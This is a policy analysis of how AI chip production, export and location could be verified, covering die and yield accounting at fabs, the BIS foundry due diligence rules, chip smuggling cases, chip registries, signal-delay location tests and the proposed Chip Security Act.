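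The larger gap is that export controls are not reciprocal. An export licence does not let Chinese inspectors into a datacentre in Texas, and an agreement that limited both countries would need new American law as well as new inspectors. China would also want some assurance that accepting checks would reliably get it chips. US policy on the H200 chip offers little such assurance, since BIS dropped its presumption of refusal in January 2026 and Congress was moving towards tighter controls by December.

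The length of the ban in the AI Overwatch Act could therefore matter a good deal. Once a temporary ban expired, an administration could offer Blackwell-level chips in exchange for inspections. Under a permanent ban, it would first have to persuade Congress to change the law, and the offer would be worth less by then if Chinese factories had caught up.

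## Whether chips can be counted at the fab and the packaging plant

If governments traded chips for inspections, they would have to agree on how many chips the factories make. Outsiders' estimates are too imprecise for this. For example, analysts' figures for TSMC's packaging capacity at the end of 2025 differ by up to 10,000 wafers a month, or 150,000 chips if each wafer holds 15 (an illustrative number). Inspectors would therefore need the manufacturers' records and some way to check them.

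### What the plants could declare

| Item | What the company would declare | What inspectors could compare it with | What would stay in doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines | Serial numbers, locations and wafers processed | The maker's deliveries and service visits | Which products the wafers were for |
| Wafer starts (blank wafers put into production) | The number for each product | Purchases of blank wafers and machine logs | Whether the plant named the product correctly |
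| Dies per wafer | A number fixed by the design | One finished wafer | Very little |
| Yield | Dies that passed and failed | Test records and the failed dies | Whether the failed dies really failed |
| Memory stacks | Stacks received, used and scrapped | The memory makers' shipments | Stacks from undeclared suppliers |
| Packaging capacity | Machines and their maximum output | Machine logs | How much of the capacity the plant used |
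| Finished chips | Serial numbers | Deliveries to server makers | Where the chips went next |

Inspectors would need to know how many wafers a fab starts for each product as well as in total. A fab that starts 100,000 wafers a month, mostly for phones, could switch 1,000 of them to AI chips without changing its total. Those 1,000 wafers would become about 20,000 finished chips.

### Six hundred missing dies

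Those 1,000 wafers hold 60 dies each, or 60,000 in all. At a yield of 70 per cent, 42,000 dies work, and at 71 per cent, 42,600 do. An inspector who can't tell which yield is right can't account for 600 dies.

The uncertainty in the count grows with output. If a company reports a yield of 70 per cent and makes five million chips a year, an error of one percentage point in the yield changes the count by about 71,000 chips. This is far too many to ignore, since ten thousand fast chips are enough for a very large training run.

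Because yield varies from one batch to the next, inspectors can't rely on the usual figure and need a record of every die. When a wafer is finished, a machine tests each die and stores the result by position in a file called a wafer map. Whatever the yield, the passes and failures across the 1,000 maps must add up to 60,000. Inspectors can then account for every die, as they do for numbered fuel assemblies, by checking that the 42,000 that passed went to the packaging plant and the 18,000 that failed are in the reject bin.

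A dishonest manager could record 600 good dies as failures and remove them, but the reject bin would be 600 dies short. He could fill the gap with other failed dies, but those would have to come from unrecorded wafers. Or he could leave the good dies in the bin until the inspectors had gone. To guard against this, inspectors could retest some of the rejects. Retesting 69 of the 18,000 would give them a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one that works, according to the formula the IAEA uses for containers.

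The plant would have to keep its rejects until someone had counted them. This would take little space, since 18,000 large dies at full wafer thickness have a volume of about 11 litres. A bigger obstacle is that anyone who counts the rejects learns the yield, which the companies keep secret. Designers also sell some partly faulty dies as slower products, with the faulty circuits switched off, so the account would need a separate entry for these.

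### Packaging as a second count

A fab's records can balance and still be false if the plant has run wafers it never declared. Inspectors have another chance to notice at the packaging plant, because a die is of little use for large-scale AI until it is joined to memory. They also have fewer other products to sort through there, because CoWoS plants work mostly on AI chips.

In the example, the 42,000 good dies make 21,000 packages, of which 20,370 work and 630 go to scrap. If each package has eight memory stacks, the plant should have used 168,000 stacks. To turn 600 hidden dies into 300 extra packages, a manager would need another 2,400 stacks and 300 interposers. The memory maker would have records of shipping those stacks, so the manager would have to explain where they went. He could claim they were scrapped, but inspectors could ask to see them.

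The memory count is especially useful because TSMC both makes and packages the dies for most leading AI chips. A dishonest management at TSMC could falsify both its fab and packaging records, but would have a harder time falsifying the records of memory makers such as SK Hynix or Micron. Samsung is a special case because it makes memory as well as running fabs and packaging chips.

None of this helps if the dies leave the fab loose and go to a packaging plant that reports to nobody.

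### The TSMC dies in Huawei's processors

Huawei appears to have obtained a very large number of dies in roughly this way. In October 2024 the research firm TechInsights took apart Huawei's Ascend 910B AI processor and found a TSMC die inside, although US controls barred TSMC from supplying Huawei. Reuters' *U.S. Ordered TSMC to Halt Shipments to China of Chips* (2024) reports that the die matched one TSMC had made for the Chinese chip designer Sophgo, and that TSMC then stopped supplying Sophgo. Reuters could not find out how the die had reached Huawei.

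John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House Select Committee on China (2026), is less cautious. In a letter to the Commerce Department, he calls Sophgo a front company and writes that Huawei got "millions" of dies through it in 2023 and 2024. He puts the value of the wafers at about $500 million and TSMC's possible penalty at $1 billion. His wafer and die figures are at least consistent with each other. At an assumed $10,000 each, $500 million buys 50,000 wafers. With 60 dies per wafer and a 70 per cent yield, those wafers contain 2.1 million good dies.

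Better accounts at TSMC would not have revealed the diversion, because the wafers were already on its books and the dies went to the customer that had ordered them. The deception was about what the dies were and who wanted them. *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that fabs found it very hard to detect customers who misstated a design's performance.

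A count at the packaging stage would probably have caught the diversion of Sophgo's dies to Huawei. Sophgo would have had to name the plant that received its dies, and inspectors could have compared TSMC's shipments with the finished Sophgo chips leaving that plant. Yield losses could not have explained a gap of millions of dies. But the comparison would have worked only if inspectors could visit the plant or had reason to trust it, since Sophgo could have supplied false paperwork. A teardown of a finished product did catch the diversion, but by then Huawei probably had most of the dies.

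The Commerce Department responded within weeks by requiring TSMC to stop shipping AI chips of 7-nanometre or more advanced designs to Chinese customers from 11 November 2024. BIS followed with a general rule in January 2025.

### The presumption of January 2025

The foundry due diligence rule, as lawyers call it, is the one scheme in force that makes fabs and packaging plants check what they are producing. (A foundry is a fab that makes chips to other companies' designs.)

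BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) explains why the agency's earlier guidance was not enough. BIS had told fabs to be suspicious of chips with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, but smaller chips could also exceed the speed limit. A customer could also order a die with just under 50 billion transistors and have another company build it into a package that exceeded the limit. BIS also found that a chip's speed was hard to work out from its design file, and that contracts could forbid the fab from trying.

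BIS therefore chose two things that manufacturers can verify. A fab always knows which generation of its process it used, and it can work with the packager to determine how many transistors the finished chip has.

The rule reverses the burden of proof. A fab or OSAT must presume that any logic chip made on a 16- or 14-nanometre process, or a newer one, is a controlled datacentre chip that needs an export licence. In its original form, the rule let any of three parties rebut the presumption:

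- A designer that BIS had approved or authorised could vouch for the chip.
- The fab could package the chip itself, outside China and other countries under a US arms embargo, and attest that it had fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- An approved OSAT could package the chip and attest to the same count.

The law firm WSGR also describes an alternative test for chips without high-bandwidth memory. The transistor count covers the whole package, so a customer who ordered dies with 20 billion transistors each would fail the test if it put two in one package.

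Sophgo could not have vouched for its own chips under this rule, because companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China cannot be approved or authorised. TSMC or an approved OSAT would have had to package the chips and count the transistors. Otherwise, the loose dies could not legally have left TSMC without a BIS licence.

The first list of approved designers had 33 companies, including Nvidia, AMD, Apple, Alphabet and Amazon. The list of approved OSATs had 24, including Amkor, ASE, Samsung and TSMC itself. BIS and other agencies considered each company's compliance history, ownership and ability to prevent diversion. There is no list of approved fabs, according to WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* (2025).

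Authorised designers are companies that BIS has not yet vetted but considers fairly low-risk. They must have their headquarters in Taiwan or one of a group of mostly allied countries, and must give the fab information about themselves to pass on. BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved their deadline to apply for approval from 13 April 2026 to 31 December 2026. After that date, a designer keeps its authorised status for 180 days from its application, so one that applies on the last day keeps it until 29 June 2027.

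Every quarter, fabs must report to BIS on the controlled chips they make for authorised designers. The report lists the designer, the products and the number sold. It also includes a form with questions that might expose a front company, such as whether a freight forwarder is the final destination or whether anyone seems to be overpaying.

These reports come closer to a production account than anything else in the export controls, but they omit most AI chips. Fabs don't have to file them for approved designers, including all four big American ones. The reports also give quantities sold, but not wafer starts or scrap. BIS wanted to watch unfamiliar customers, and the reports may serve that purpose reasonably well. To count the world's AI chips, BIS would have to extend the reporting requirement to chips made for Nvidia and the other large designers, and ask the fabs for their wafer and test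 records.

### What changed in November 2026

By 2026 it was unclear whether the rule was still fully in force. Its worldwide licence requirement had first appeared in the unenforced AI Diffusion Rule. Moolenaar warned in August that a fab might conclude it no longer had to check its customers, though he believed TSMC and others were still complying. He suggested, as one remedy, putting the requirement in a different part of the regulations, and BIS did so in November. According to National Law Review (2026), a fab or OSAT now needs a licence to send a controlled chip to any destination if the designer is neither approved nor authorised.

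For designers that are located in certain countries or have their ultimate parent there, the same rule removed two of the three ways to rebut the presumption. These designers can no longer rebut it with a transistor count, whether the count comes from the fab or from an approved OSAT. The countries are Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil and those in three groups that BIS treats as higher-risk, which include China.

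| Designer's location or ultimate parent | Ways to rebut before 19 November 2026 | Ways to rebut since |
|---|---|---|
| China or another country under a US arms embargo | Transistor count by the fab or an approved OSAT | None, so the chip needs a licence |
| The five newly listed countries, and others in the higher-risk groups | Transistor count, or BIS approval of the designer | BIS approval, or authorised status for the few that qualify |
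| Taiwan and the mostly allied countries | Transistor count, approval or authorised status | The same |
| Anywhere else | Transistor count or approval | The same |

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) justifies the change as giving the government oversight of companies that use advanced fabs in third countries. Some Chinese designers of AI chips still had access to TSMC's 7-nanometre process until the rule took effect, according to a source cited in The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs*. TSMC had been checking whether the computing power of certain Chinese designs was below the limit. It has since told staff to halt affected orders at 16 nanometres and below unless the customer gets a licence. Chinese designers can generally still use its older 28- and 40-nanometre processes for chips without high-bandwidth memory or advanced packaging.

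The change also affects chips that aren't for datacentres. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* relays a Nikkei Asia report that TSMC had held back shipments to Chinese and other designers while it reviewed them. A source told Nikkei that phone processors and chips for self-driving cars were among those affected. *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), by the law firm Holland & Knight, explains that Israeli designers can't qualify as authorised, so their orders face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them.

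The transistor count was the part of the rule most like a safeguard, because it let a Chinese company's chip pass if a manufacturer had verified that it had few enough transistors. Whether a chip passes now depends on who designed it. This makes the rule harder to cheat with a false description of the chip, but a company could still lie about its owners. For example, a Chinese firm that secretly controlled a designer in Germany could present it as German and use the old routes. TSMC has responded by looking more closely at customers' parent companies, main shareholders, packaging providers and shipping routes.

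### Checking that a chip matches its design

Even a perfect count would not show that every chip was built as its designer declared. A plant might make some chips that run faster than the agreed limit, or leave a weakness in the security features that inspectors later rely on.

A chip's speed is easier to check than a hidden weakness. The laboratories that test H200s before export to China already compare each shipment's capabilities with the application. But a hidden weakness might not affect the chip's normal performance, so inspectors would also have to look at the circuits.

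Aarne and Petrie describe how they might do this for the extra processor they would like to add to AI chips. Chipmaking machines could be locked so that they produced only the approved design, unless an international representative authorised a change. An organisation other than the manufacturer would test every processor, at a site chosen at random for each one. Inspectors would examine about one finished device in a thousand much more thoroughly, trying to make it misbehave and checking that it shut down when tampered with. They would also take detailed images of the circuits in some of these devices and compare them with the approved design.

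If a plant altered 1,000 devices, inspectors who sampled one in every thousand devices would have a 63 per cent chance of picking at least one altered device. Tripling the sample would raise the chance to 95 per cent. Inspectors would still have to recognise the alteration. If they did so half the time, their chance of catching the plant with the smaller sample would be 39 per cent.

The method is much weaker when only a few devices have been altered. With ten, the chance of picking one is about 1 per cent. Aarne and Petrie accept that someone who wanted to copy a powerful model out of a protected system might need to compromise only one device. They therefore propose distributing finished devices to customers at random, so that an attacker could not count on receiving the altered ones. This protects better against tampering during production than against an attacker who can tamper with a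 device he already has.

### Secret fabs

A state could avoid all these checks by building an undeclared fab. Baker proposes looking for such fabs through purchases of machines and materials. Aarne and Petrie propose registering both the machines and the fabs and inspecting them at random.

A single missing machine would matter a great deal. ASML's current EUV model handles 230 wafers an hour, but each wafer has to pass through once for every layer that needs the finest patterns. If a wafer needs 15 passes and the machine runs half the time, one machine could process about 67,000 wafers a year, enough for nearly 1.4 million chips on the figures used above.

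By the same arithmetic, such a fab would be hard to hide. ASML makes only a few dozen of these machines a year and knows where it delivers each one. The secret fab would also need many other kinds of machine, advanced packaging, and about 11 million memory stacks a year. The main suppliers are effectively sold out, so an order of that size would attract attention. A smaller fab would be easier to hide but would make fewer chips.

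These obstacles are much lower for a state that can make the machines and the memory itself.

### China's own fabs and memory makers

China can keep its chip output from foreign inspectors without a secret fab. SMIC, its largest contract chipmaker, operates openly but has no obligation to report its wafer output to anyone abroad. Chinese fabs can make advanced chips without EUV machines by using an older kind of lithography and exposing the finest layers several times, which is slower and tends to lower the yield. The older machines are a poor guide to AI chip production because they also print many ordinary chips.

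The evidence from 2026 suggests that these fabs could not meet Chinese demand, though it doesn't show how large the shortfall was. Some Chinese AI chip designers were still using TSMC in November, despite the legal risk. The licence applications for American chips also show heavy Chinese demand, but they don't measure the shortage directly, because some buyers may have wanted Nvidia's chips for their speed or because they already had software that runs on them.

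Counting Huawei's sales would not measure Chinese production. If Huawei did get millions of dies from TSMC, it could have stored them and packaged them years later. An outsider who assumed that Chinese fabs had made every die in Huawei's processors would overestimate what those fabs can do. Taking apart samples from each batch would show where the dies came from.

Memory has the same problem. The United States has restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory since December 2024, so Chinese designers depend on old stockpiles, smuggled memory or domestic suppliers such as CXMT, China's largest maker of DRAM. The accounts of SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron would not include CXMT's output. Inspectors at a Chinese memory plant would learn most by watching the step that joins DRAM dies into stacks, since the dies are much like those for ordinary computers.

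Washington has more information about foreign-owned plants in China. Samsung's, SK Hynix's and Intel's plants there could once receive American equipment without a separate licence for each shipment. They lost that status at the end of 2025, and BIS (2026) introduced a special licence for fabs a few days later. Licence files can show which American machines enter a plant, but not which Chinese machines it uses or how many wafers it makes.

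The November rule may make Chinese production harder to count. Chinese designers who can no longer use TSMC will probably take some of their orders to SMIC and other domestic fabs. They may get fewer or slower chips, which is the purpose of the rule. But TSMC checked their designs and knew how many wafers it made for them, and foreign inspectors cannot check either at SMIC. The Match Act, which would tighten controls on chipmaking equipment, might limit those fabs' output but would not let outsiders count it. China would have to open its fabs to inspectors, and it would probably demand the same access to TSMC's plants and those in the United States.

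## Whether chips can be followed after they are sold

Inspectors who had counted every chip at the packaging plant would still need to find out where each one went. A serial number can help, as reporters showed in November 2026. The Chinese company Shanghai Shuoyao had pledged a rack of 72 Blackwell chips as security for a loan, and the loan filings gave the rack's serial number. Bloomberg reporters typed the number into a public warranty database and found that Gigabyte, a Taiwanese server maker, had built the rack, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*. Sending such chips to China without a US licence is illegal. Gigabyte at first declined to discuss the sale, but later confirmed that the servers had gone to a customer in Malaysia, as *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers* reports.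 It is unclear how the rack got to Shanghai.

### Serial numbers and a registry

The chips could no longer be traced because a manufacturer's records usually end with its first customer. Nvidia sells some chips directly and others through server builders. Those builders may sell to distributors, which supply many small resellers. A chip registry like the one Belfield proposes would track chips beyond the first customer if each owner had to report every sale or move.

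BIS has no such registry. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) explains that BIS's licence files and export filings show how many chips a buyer has received in total, but not how many it still has. Some datacentre operators that BIS has approved in advance are an exception, since they must keep inventory logs and report twice a year.

The law also gives sellers little reason to follow their chips. Nvidia and the server builders are liable for what a reseller does only if they know it intends to divert the chips, although they are not allowed to deliberately ignore warning signs. Foreign resellers are also liable under US law, but BIS may need another government's help to see their records.

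*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends making one organisation responsible for knowing where each chip should be, however often it changes hands. That organisation could be BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party. Its registry would contain only what owners had reported, so someone would still have to check that the chips were where the registry listed them.

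### What is known about smuggling

CSET calls the diversion of AI chips to China indisputable but says its exact volume is unknown. The available figures are hard to combine because they measure different things. C4ADS, a non-profit research group, identified $13.4 million worth of Nvidia chips moving along South-East Asian trade routes between 2022 and 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. That figure covers only the shipments the researchers could identify. The office of Senator Mike Rounds cites reports of at least eight Chinese networks with deals of more than $100 million each, which implies at least $800 million in total. US officials believe the trade is worth billions, but this is an estimate, since the participants hide what they trade.

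The court cases suggest the larger figures are plausible. In November 2025 the Justice Department announced charges over an alleged scheme to smuggle chips to China through Thailand and Malaysia. In March 2026 it charged three men with conspiring to smuggle AI chips worth billions of dollars, according to Asianet Newsable. The three had ties to the American server maker Super Micro, and one was an executive there. Prosecutors still have to prove these accusations.

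The largest open investigation concerns Megaspeed, the Singapore company that the Commerce Department blacklisted in November 2026. Megaspeed began in 2023 and grew into Nvidia's largest customer in South-East Asia, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026). C4ADS links it to $4.6 billion of hardware purchases, though buying that much is not evidence of smuggling. American authorities have been investigating since 2024 whether Megaspeed diverted chips to China, and Singapore has its own inquiry. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

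Bloomberg found a gap of about 50,000 chips between Megaspeed's deliveries and what Nvidia had told the US government, according to LB.ua's *Bloomberg* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the reporting. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said the company studied Megaspeed's deployments and "counted every one". Nvidia also says it cut Megaspeed off in 2025, but *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bloomberg found later imports. Both may be true, since a company cut off by Nvidia might still buy from a reseller.

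The pledged rack was in a datacentre with links to Megaspeed's founder. However, *Nvidia Blackwell chips pledged for $14M loan at Huang-linked site* (Stan, 2026) reports that Bloomberg has no evidence that Megaspeed sent hardware there, and that Shanghai Shuoyao told reporters its ties to Megaspeed were "limited to ordinary commercial cooperation".

Fifty thousand chips are about a quarter of 1 per cent of the world's frontier AI chips, but five times as many as a very large training run needs. Outsiders now have to choose between Nvidia's count and Bloomberg's. A registry would let an inspector compare the serial numbers of the chips delivered to Megaspeed with those of the chips in its datacentres.

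Employees of a smuggling company may know things that no registry would show. The proposed Stop Stealing our Chips Act would pay whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the fines that result from their information. BIS would have to open an investigation within 60 days of a credible report. The Senate has passed the bill, but it still needs the House's approval, according to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*.

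Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, has urged Nvidia to disclose which companies are buying its chips, to help prevent unauthorised re-exports. The request is not legally binding. If Nvidia agreed, Malaysian officials could compare its sales with what the country's datacentres declare.

### Inspections, cameras and returned chips

Baker's random checks of serial numbers would be the most direct way to check a registry, but serial-number stickers are easy to copy. Prosecutors allege that the men in the Super Micro case shipped the real servers to China before inspectors came and replaced them with non-working replicas bearing copied labels and serial numbers. Avellar and Grunewald therefore want inspectors to check that the equipment works and to look for signs of tampering on the labels. A stronger test is to switch a chip on and verify its identity using a secret key stored inside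 it.

Inspecting by video is cheaper than visiting. Fixed cameras can monitor a server room continuously, with each camera in view of another so that nobody can tamper with one unseen. An employee can also walk through the building with a camera while an inspector directs the route. Someone could use AI to fake either kind of video, so the inspector should ask for something nobody could have prepared, such as opening a particular rack or holding up a code chosen a moment earlier.

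BIS could also inspect chips by picking serial numbers at random and giving the owner 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a nearby American embassy or trade office. If a company had diverted 1,000 of its 10,000 chips, a request for 22 would have a 90 per cent chance of including at least one missing chip. The disruption would be small, because datacentres already replace faulty chips. One American supercomputing centre with 1,056 advanced Nvidia chips replaced about 0.45 per cent of them a year.

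The deadline may be too long, though. A flight from Shanghai to Kuala Lumpur takes about six hours, so a smuggler who quickly found the right chip might get it back in time. Avellar and Grunewald suggest requiring an established courier, whose records would make this harder to hide.

A company can also sign a statement that its chips are where it declared them to be. Such an attestation costs almost nothing and proves very little, but it makes it easier to punish a company that lied.

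None of these checks covers a chip in transit. US authorities have hidden location trackers among the chips in some high-risk shipments, according to Techzine's *US authorities trace AI servers with hidden trackers*. These trackers can produce good evidence against a particular smuggler, but they would be a poor basis for an agreement between governments.

### Measuring distance by signal delay

Inspectors can check a working chip's location remotely by timing its reply to a message. The test needs a trusted computer, called a landmark server, at a known place. The server sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with its secret key and returns. The server records how long the exchange took and checks the signature against the matching public key to confirm which chip replied.

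Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond. If the reply arrives after 5 milliseconds, the signal has covered at most 1,000 km there and back, so the chip is within 500 km of the server. In general:

maximum distance in km = 100 × round-trip time in milliseconds.

The reply time gives only an upper limit on the chip's distance, because cables rarely run straight, network equipment adds delays, and the chip takes time to compute its signature. A chip that replies over fibre in 5 milliseconds could be in the next building, but it could not be 600 km away.

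The limit's usefulness depends on how far away the nearest relevant border is. China's island province of Hainan is nearly 2,000 km from Singapore, so a chip that replies to a Singapore server within 15 milliseconds cannot be in Hainan or on the Chinese mainland. Hanoi is only about 140 km from the Chinese border, so a chip there would have to reply to a local server within 1.4 milliseconds to show that it was not in China. *AI compute governance*, a forum post on the method, gives an example of a network six times slower than light in fibre. At that speed, the server would have to be within about 23 km of the Hanoi chip.

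A smuggler might try to answer through a proxy, a computer in an approved country that relays messages. Even if the proxy were next to the landmark server in Kuala Lumpur, the message would still have to travel to the chip in Shanghai and back, which takes at least 37 milliseconds over fibre. The smuggler could also build a direct radio link, which is faster than fibre. Radio signals travel through air at about 300 km per millisecond, so a chip on such a link could reply within 5 milliseconds from 750 km away. Some systems instead estimate a chip's position from typical network delays. These are easier to deceive, because a chip on an unusually fast private line would appear closer than it is.

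Stealing the secret key would defeat the test, because a computer in Kuala Lumpur could then sign on behalf of a chip in Shanghai. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel warn that someone with physical access to a chip might be able to extract its key. They propose recognising each chip by a hardware fingerprint instead, and identified chips with up to 100 per cent accuracy in small-scale tests. The method would need to be tested on far more chips before anyone could rely on it. An attacker could also take over a landmark server and falsify its measurements.

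A successful test shows that the chip, or someone who has its key, was within a certain distance of the server at that moment. It doesn't show who is using the chip or what the chip is computing. Finding that out requires separate checks inside the datacentre. The test also can't locate a chip that is switched off, such as one in a warehouse or on a ship.

However, a long period without a response is informative if a registry lists the chip as installed. An owner of 100,000 chips could expect to replace about 450 a year at the supercomputing centre's rate. If 5,000 stopped responding, an inspector could reasonably ask to see them.

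Where a datacentre has no outside connection, its machines could instead keep checking that they are still together. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes this as less intrusive than tracking. A thief would have to move the whole group at once to avoid detection, but the check would not show an inspector which country the machines were in.

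### How the methods compare

Avellar and Grunewald looked for methods that the United States could introduce within about a year, and rated ten of them. Readiness in the table is how far people already use a method or something similar, which the paper calls maturity. Intrusiveness is how much access a method needs to a company's premises, systems or private information.

| Method | Readiness | Effectiveness | Intrusiveness |
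|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing chips through export documents | Relatively established | Low | Not invasive |
| On-site inspections | Established | High | Invasive |
| Fixed video cameras | Relatively established | Medium | Relatively invasive, for setup only |
| Video walkthroughs | Relatively established | Medium | Relatively invasive |
| Random return requests | Novel | High | Relatively invasive |
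| Signal delay | Novel | High | Not invasive |
| Stricter checks on buyers | Established | Medium | Not invasive |
| Audits of those checks | Relatively established | Medium | Not invasive |
| Comparing declared use with the buyer's business | Relatively established | Low | Not invasive |
| Audits of computing supplied by cloud companies | Novel | Medium | Relatively invasive |

The first six methods are about where a chip is, and the rest are about who has it and why. Stricter checks on buyers, for example, look for a company's hidden owners before a sale but can't show what the company does with the chips afterwards.

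The ratings are the researchers' own judgements, not test results, and some look generous. A high rating is supposed to mean that even a state-linked group would find the method hard to evade. Signal delay is rated high, although Avellar and Grunewald themselves list several ways to evade it. On-site inspections are also rated high, although the replicas in the Super Micro case were meant to deceive inspectors. The ratings make more sense if the methods support one another. For example, regular delay tests could identify suspicious sites for inspectors to visit.

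CSET recommends much the same combination but is more cautious. It considers delay tests more robust than video or mailed-in chips, whereas Avellar and Grunewald rate mailed-in chips as highly as delay tests. CSET also thinks that the shortcomings of location checks have had too little attention, and that the checks would be useful mainly for generating leads and raising smugglers' costs.

Neither report finds the cost prohibitive. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the firmware would cost under $1 million and the landmark servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an earlier paper from the think tank where Grunewald works, estimated that a system would cost less than $1 million over several years. Even the higher figures are tiny compared with Nvidia's revenue. Inspections are more expensive, and BIS has few staff, so Avellar and Grunewald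 want accredited private auditors to do much of the inspecting, though no system for accrediting them exists yet.

### What the Chip Security Act would require

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved an amended version in March 2026. If the bill became law, the Commerce Department would have a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced AI chips that leave the United States or change hands abroad. The mechanism would have to show reliably, as far as practicable, whether someone has illegally diverted the chip. Chipmakers would also have to report credible information about diversion.

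The bill doesn't prescribe a method, so Commerce could accept inspections, company attestations, signal-delay tests or something else. Depending on its choice, the law could be strict or almost meaningless. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the committee's text mentions "periodic" on-site audits, which, unlike many nuclear inspections, need not be random. The wording also suggests that a chip already in a foreign datacentre might escape the requirement until it is next sold or transferred.

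As of 4 December 2026, the bill was due to go into the annual defence act but was not yet law.

### Nvidia's position on tracking

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says that in private technical discussions Nvidia's representatives told him, "yeah, of course we can do this". Foster says they put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked about it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

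Nvidia's products support Foster's account. Engineers have built a basic prototype of the delay test for the H100, and Nvidia has developed software that estimates a chip's location from delays in its communication with Nvidia's servers. The Decoder reports that the software is about as accurate as other internet-based location services. The association still has a point about testing, because Nvidia built the software for customers who want to know where their chips are, and nobody has shown that it works against an owner who wants to hide them.

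This software is part of Fleet Intelligence, which Nvidia announced in December 2025 and made generally available in May 2026. The customer installs a small program on each server, and the program sends data on the chips' temperature, power use, health and configuration to Nvidia's cloud service (Nvidia, 2026). Nvidia has published the program's code so that customers can check what it does. On Blackwell and newer chips, the program can also verify a chip's identity cryptographically, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026).

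The software was optional at first. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, pointed out that it was unlikely to stop smuggling because operators could decline to use it. In November 2026 Nvidia reportedly began to require it from South-East Asian cloud companies that wanted official partner status. On 30 November, three days before Huang faced a Senate committee, Nvidia announced that it would require Fleet Intelligence for all neoclouds outside the United States. Neoclouds are companies, such as Megaspeed, that specialise in renting out AI chips.

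Nvidia says that Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 chips, which is about half of 1 per cent of the world's frontier AI chips. It has not said when the requirement starts or how it will verify locations for BIS audits. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the company has disclosed no penalties for customers who do not comply. Nvidia could presumably refuse to sell them more chips. That might persuade a company that wants to keep growing to comply, but it would be much less effective against a front company set up for one large purchase.

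A smuggler could also install the software in Malaysia, remove it before shipping the chips, and claim that the chips had failed. Nvidia would notice only if it compared the chips it had sold with those still reporting, and sent someone to look for the others. Nvidia says it will continue to check customers' sites after delivery. But it profits from selling to these customers, so CSET recommends that an independent organisation certified by BIS run the landmark servers.

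### The objection that tracking creates a security hole

Opponents argue that hackers could attack a chip that reports its location. Hoefer warns in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage* (2025) that beacons, GPS parts or "call home" features would expose chips to manipulation and could reveal sensitive sites. Nvidia objected in similar terms to proposals for remote shutdown, writing in August 2025 that "there is no such thing as a 'good' secret backdoor", according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025).

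The objection is strong against a kill switch, because anyone who stole control of one could shut down a datacentre. A delay test is much less dangerous, because the chip only signs a random number, which doesn't let the server control the chip or see its data. The test needs no GPS receiver and uses identity keys that advanced AI chips already have. Hoefer's warning that smugglers could route the signals through proxies doesn't apply to a test based on the speed of light, since a proxy makes the reply slower. The Center for AI Safety, which campaigns for the Chip Security Act, adds that the bill allows on-site audits instead, so a secure datacentre would not have to go online.

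New firmware can still contain mistakes, and an attacker who found one might reach other parts of the chip. Engineers can reduce this risk by keeping the code small and letting outsiders examine it. A registry of all the world's AI chips would also be a valuable target for spies, since it would show how much computing power each company and country has and roughly where it is. To limit that risk, the registry could store only the country or region of sensitive sites, though inspectors would then find it harder to notice chips moving between those sites.

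The delay test also reveals less than the data many chip owners already share. Fleet Intelligence collects figures on power draw and how busy each chip is, which could help a rival estimate when a company is training a large model. A landmark server needs only the chip's identity and the time of its reply.

In an agreement between rivals, trusting the keys may be harder than trusting the measurements. The United States and China could each run their own landmark servers and time the same chips, so neither would have to rely on the other's measurements. But Chinese inspectors timing chips in Texas would need some assurance that Nvidia, an American company, had not kept copies of the keys.

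## Whether datacentre use can be verified without exposing secrets

A chip at its declared location could be used to answer customers' questions, simulate the weather or carry out part of a training run that an agreement forbids. To find out which, inspectors need evidence of what the chip computes, and chip owners regard much of that evidence as secret.

### What an operator would have to show

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) proposes six layers of verification, one of which records network traffic. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) summarises what such a scheme has to establish: that the operator's account of the work on its chips is accurate, that this work follows the rules, that the chips have done no other work, and that the operator has no other chips. A hidden datacentre would break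 the last condition, however well inspectors had checked the rest.

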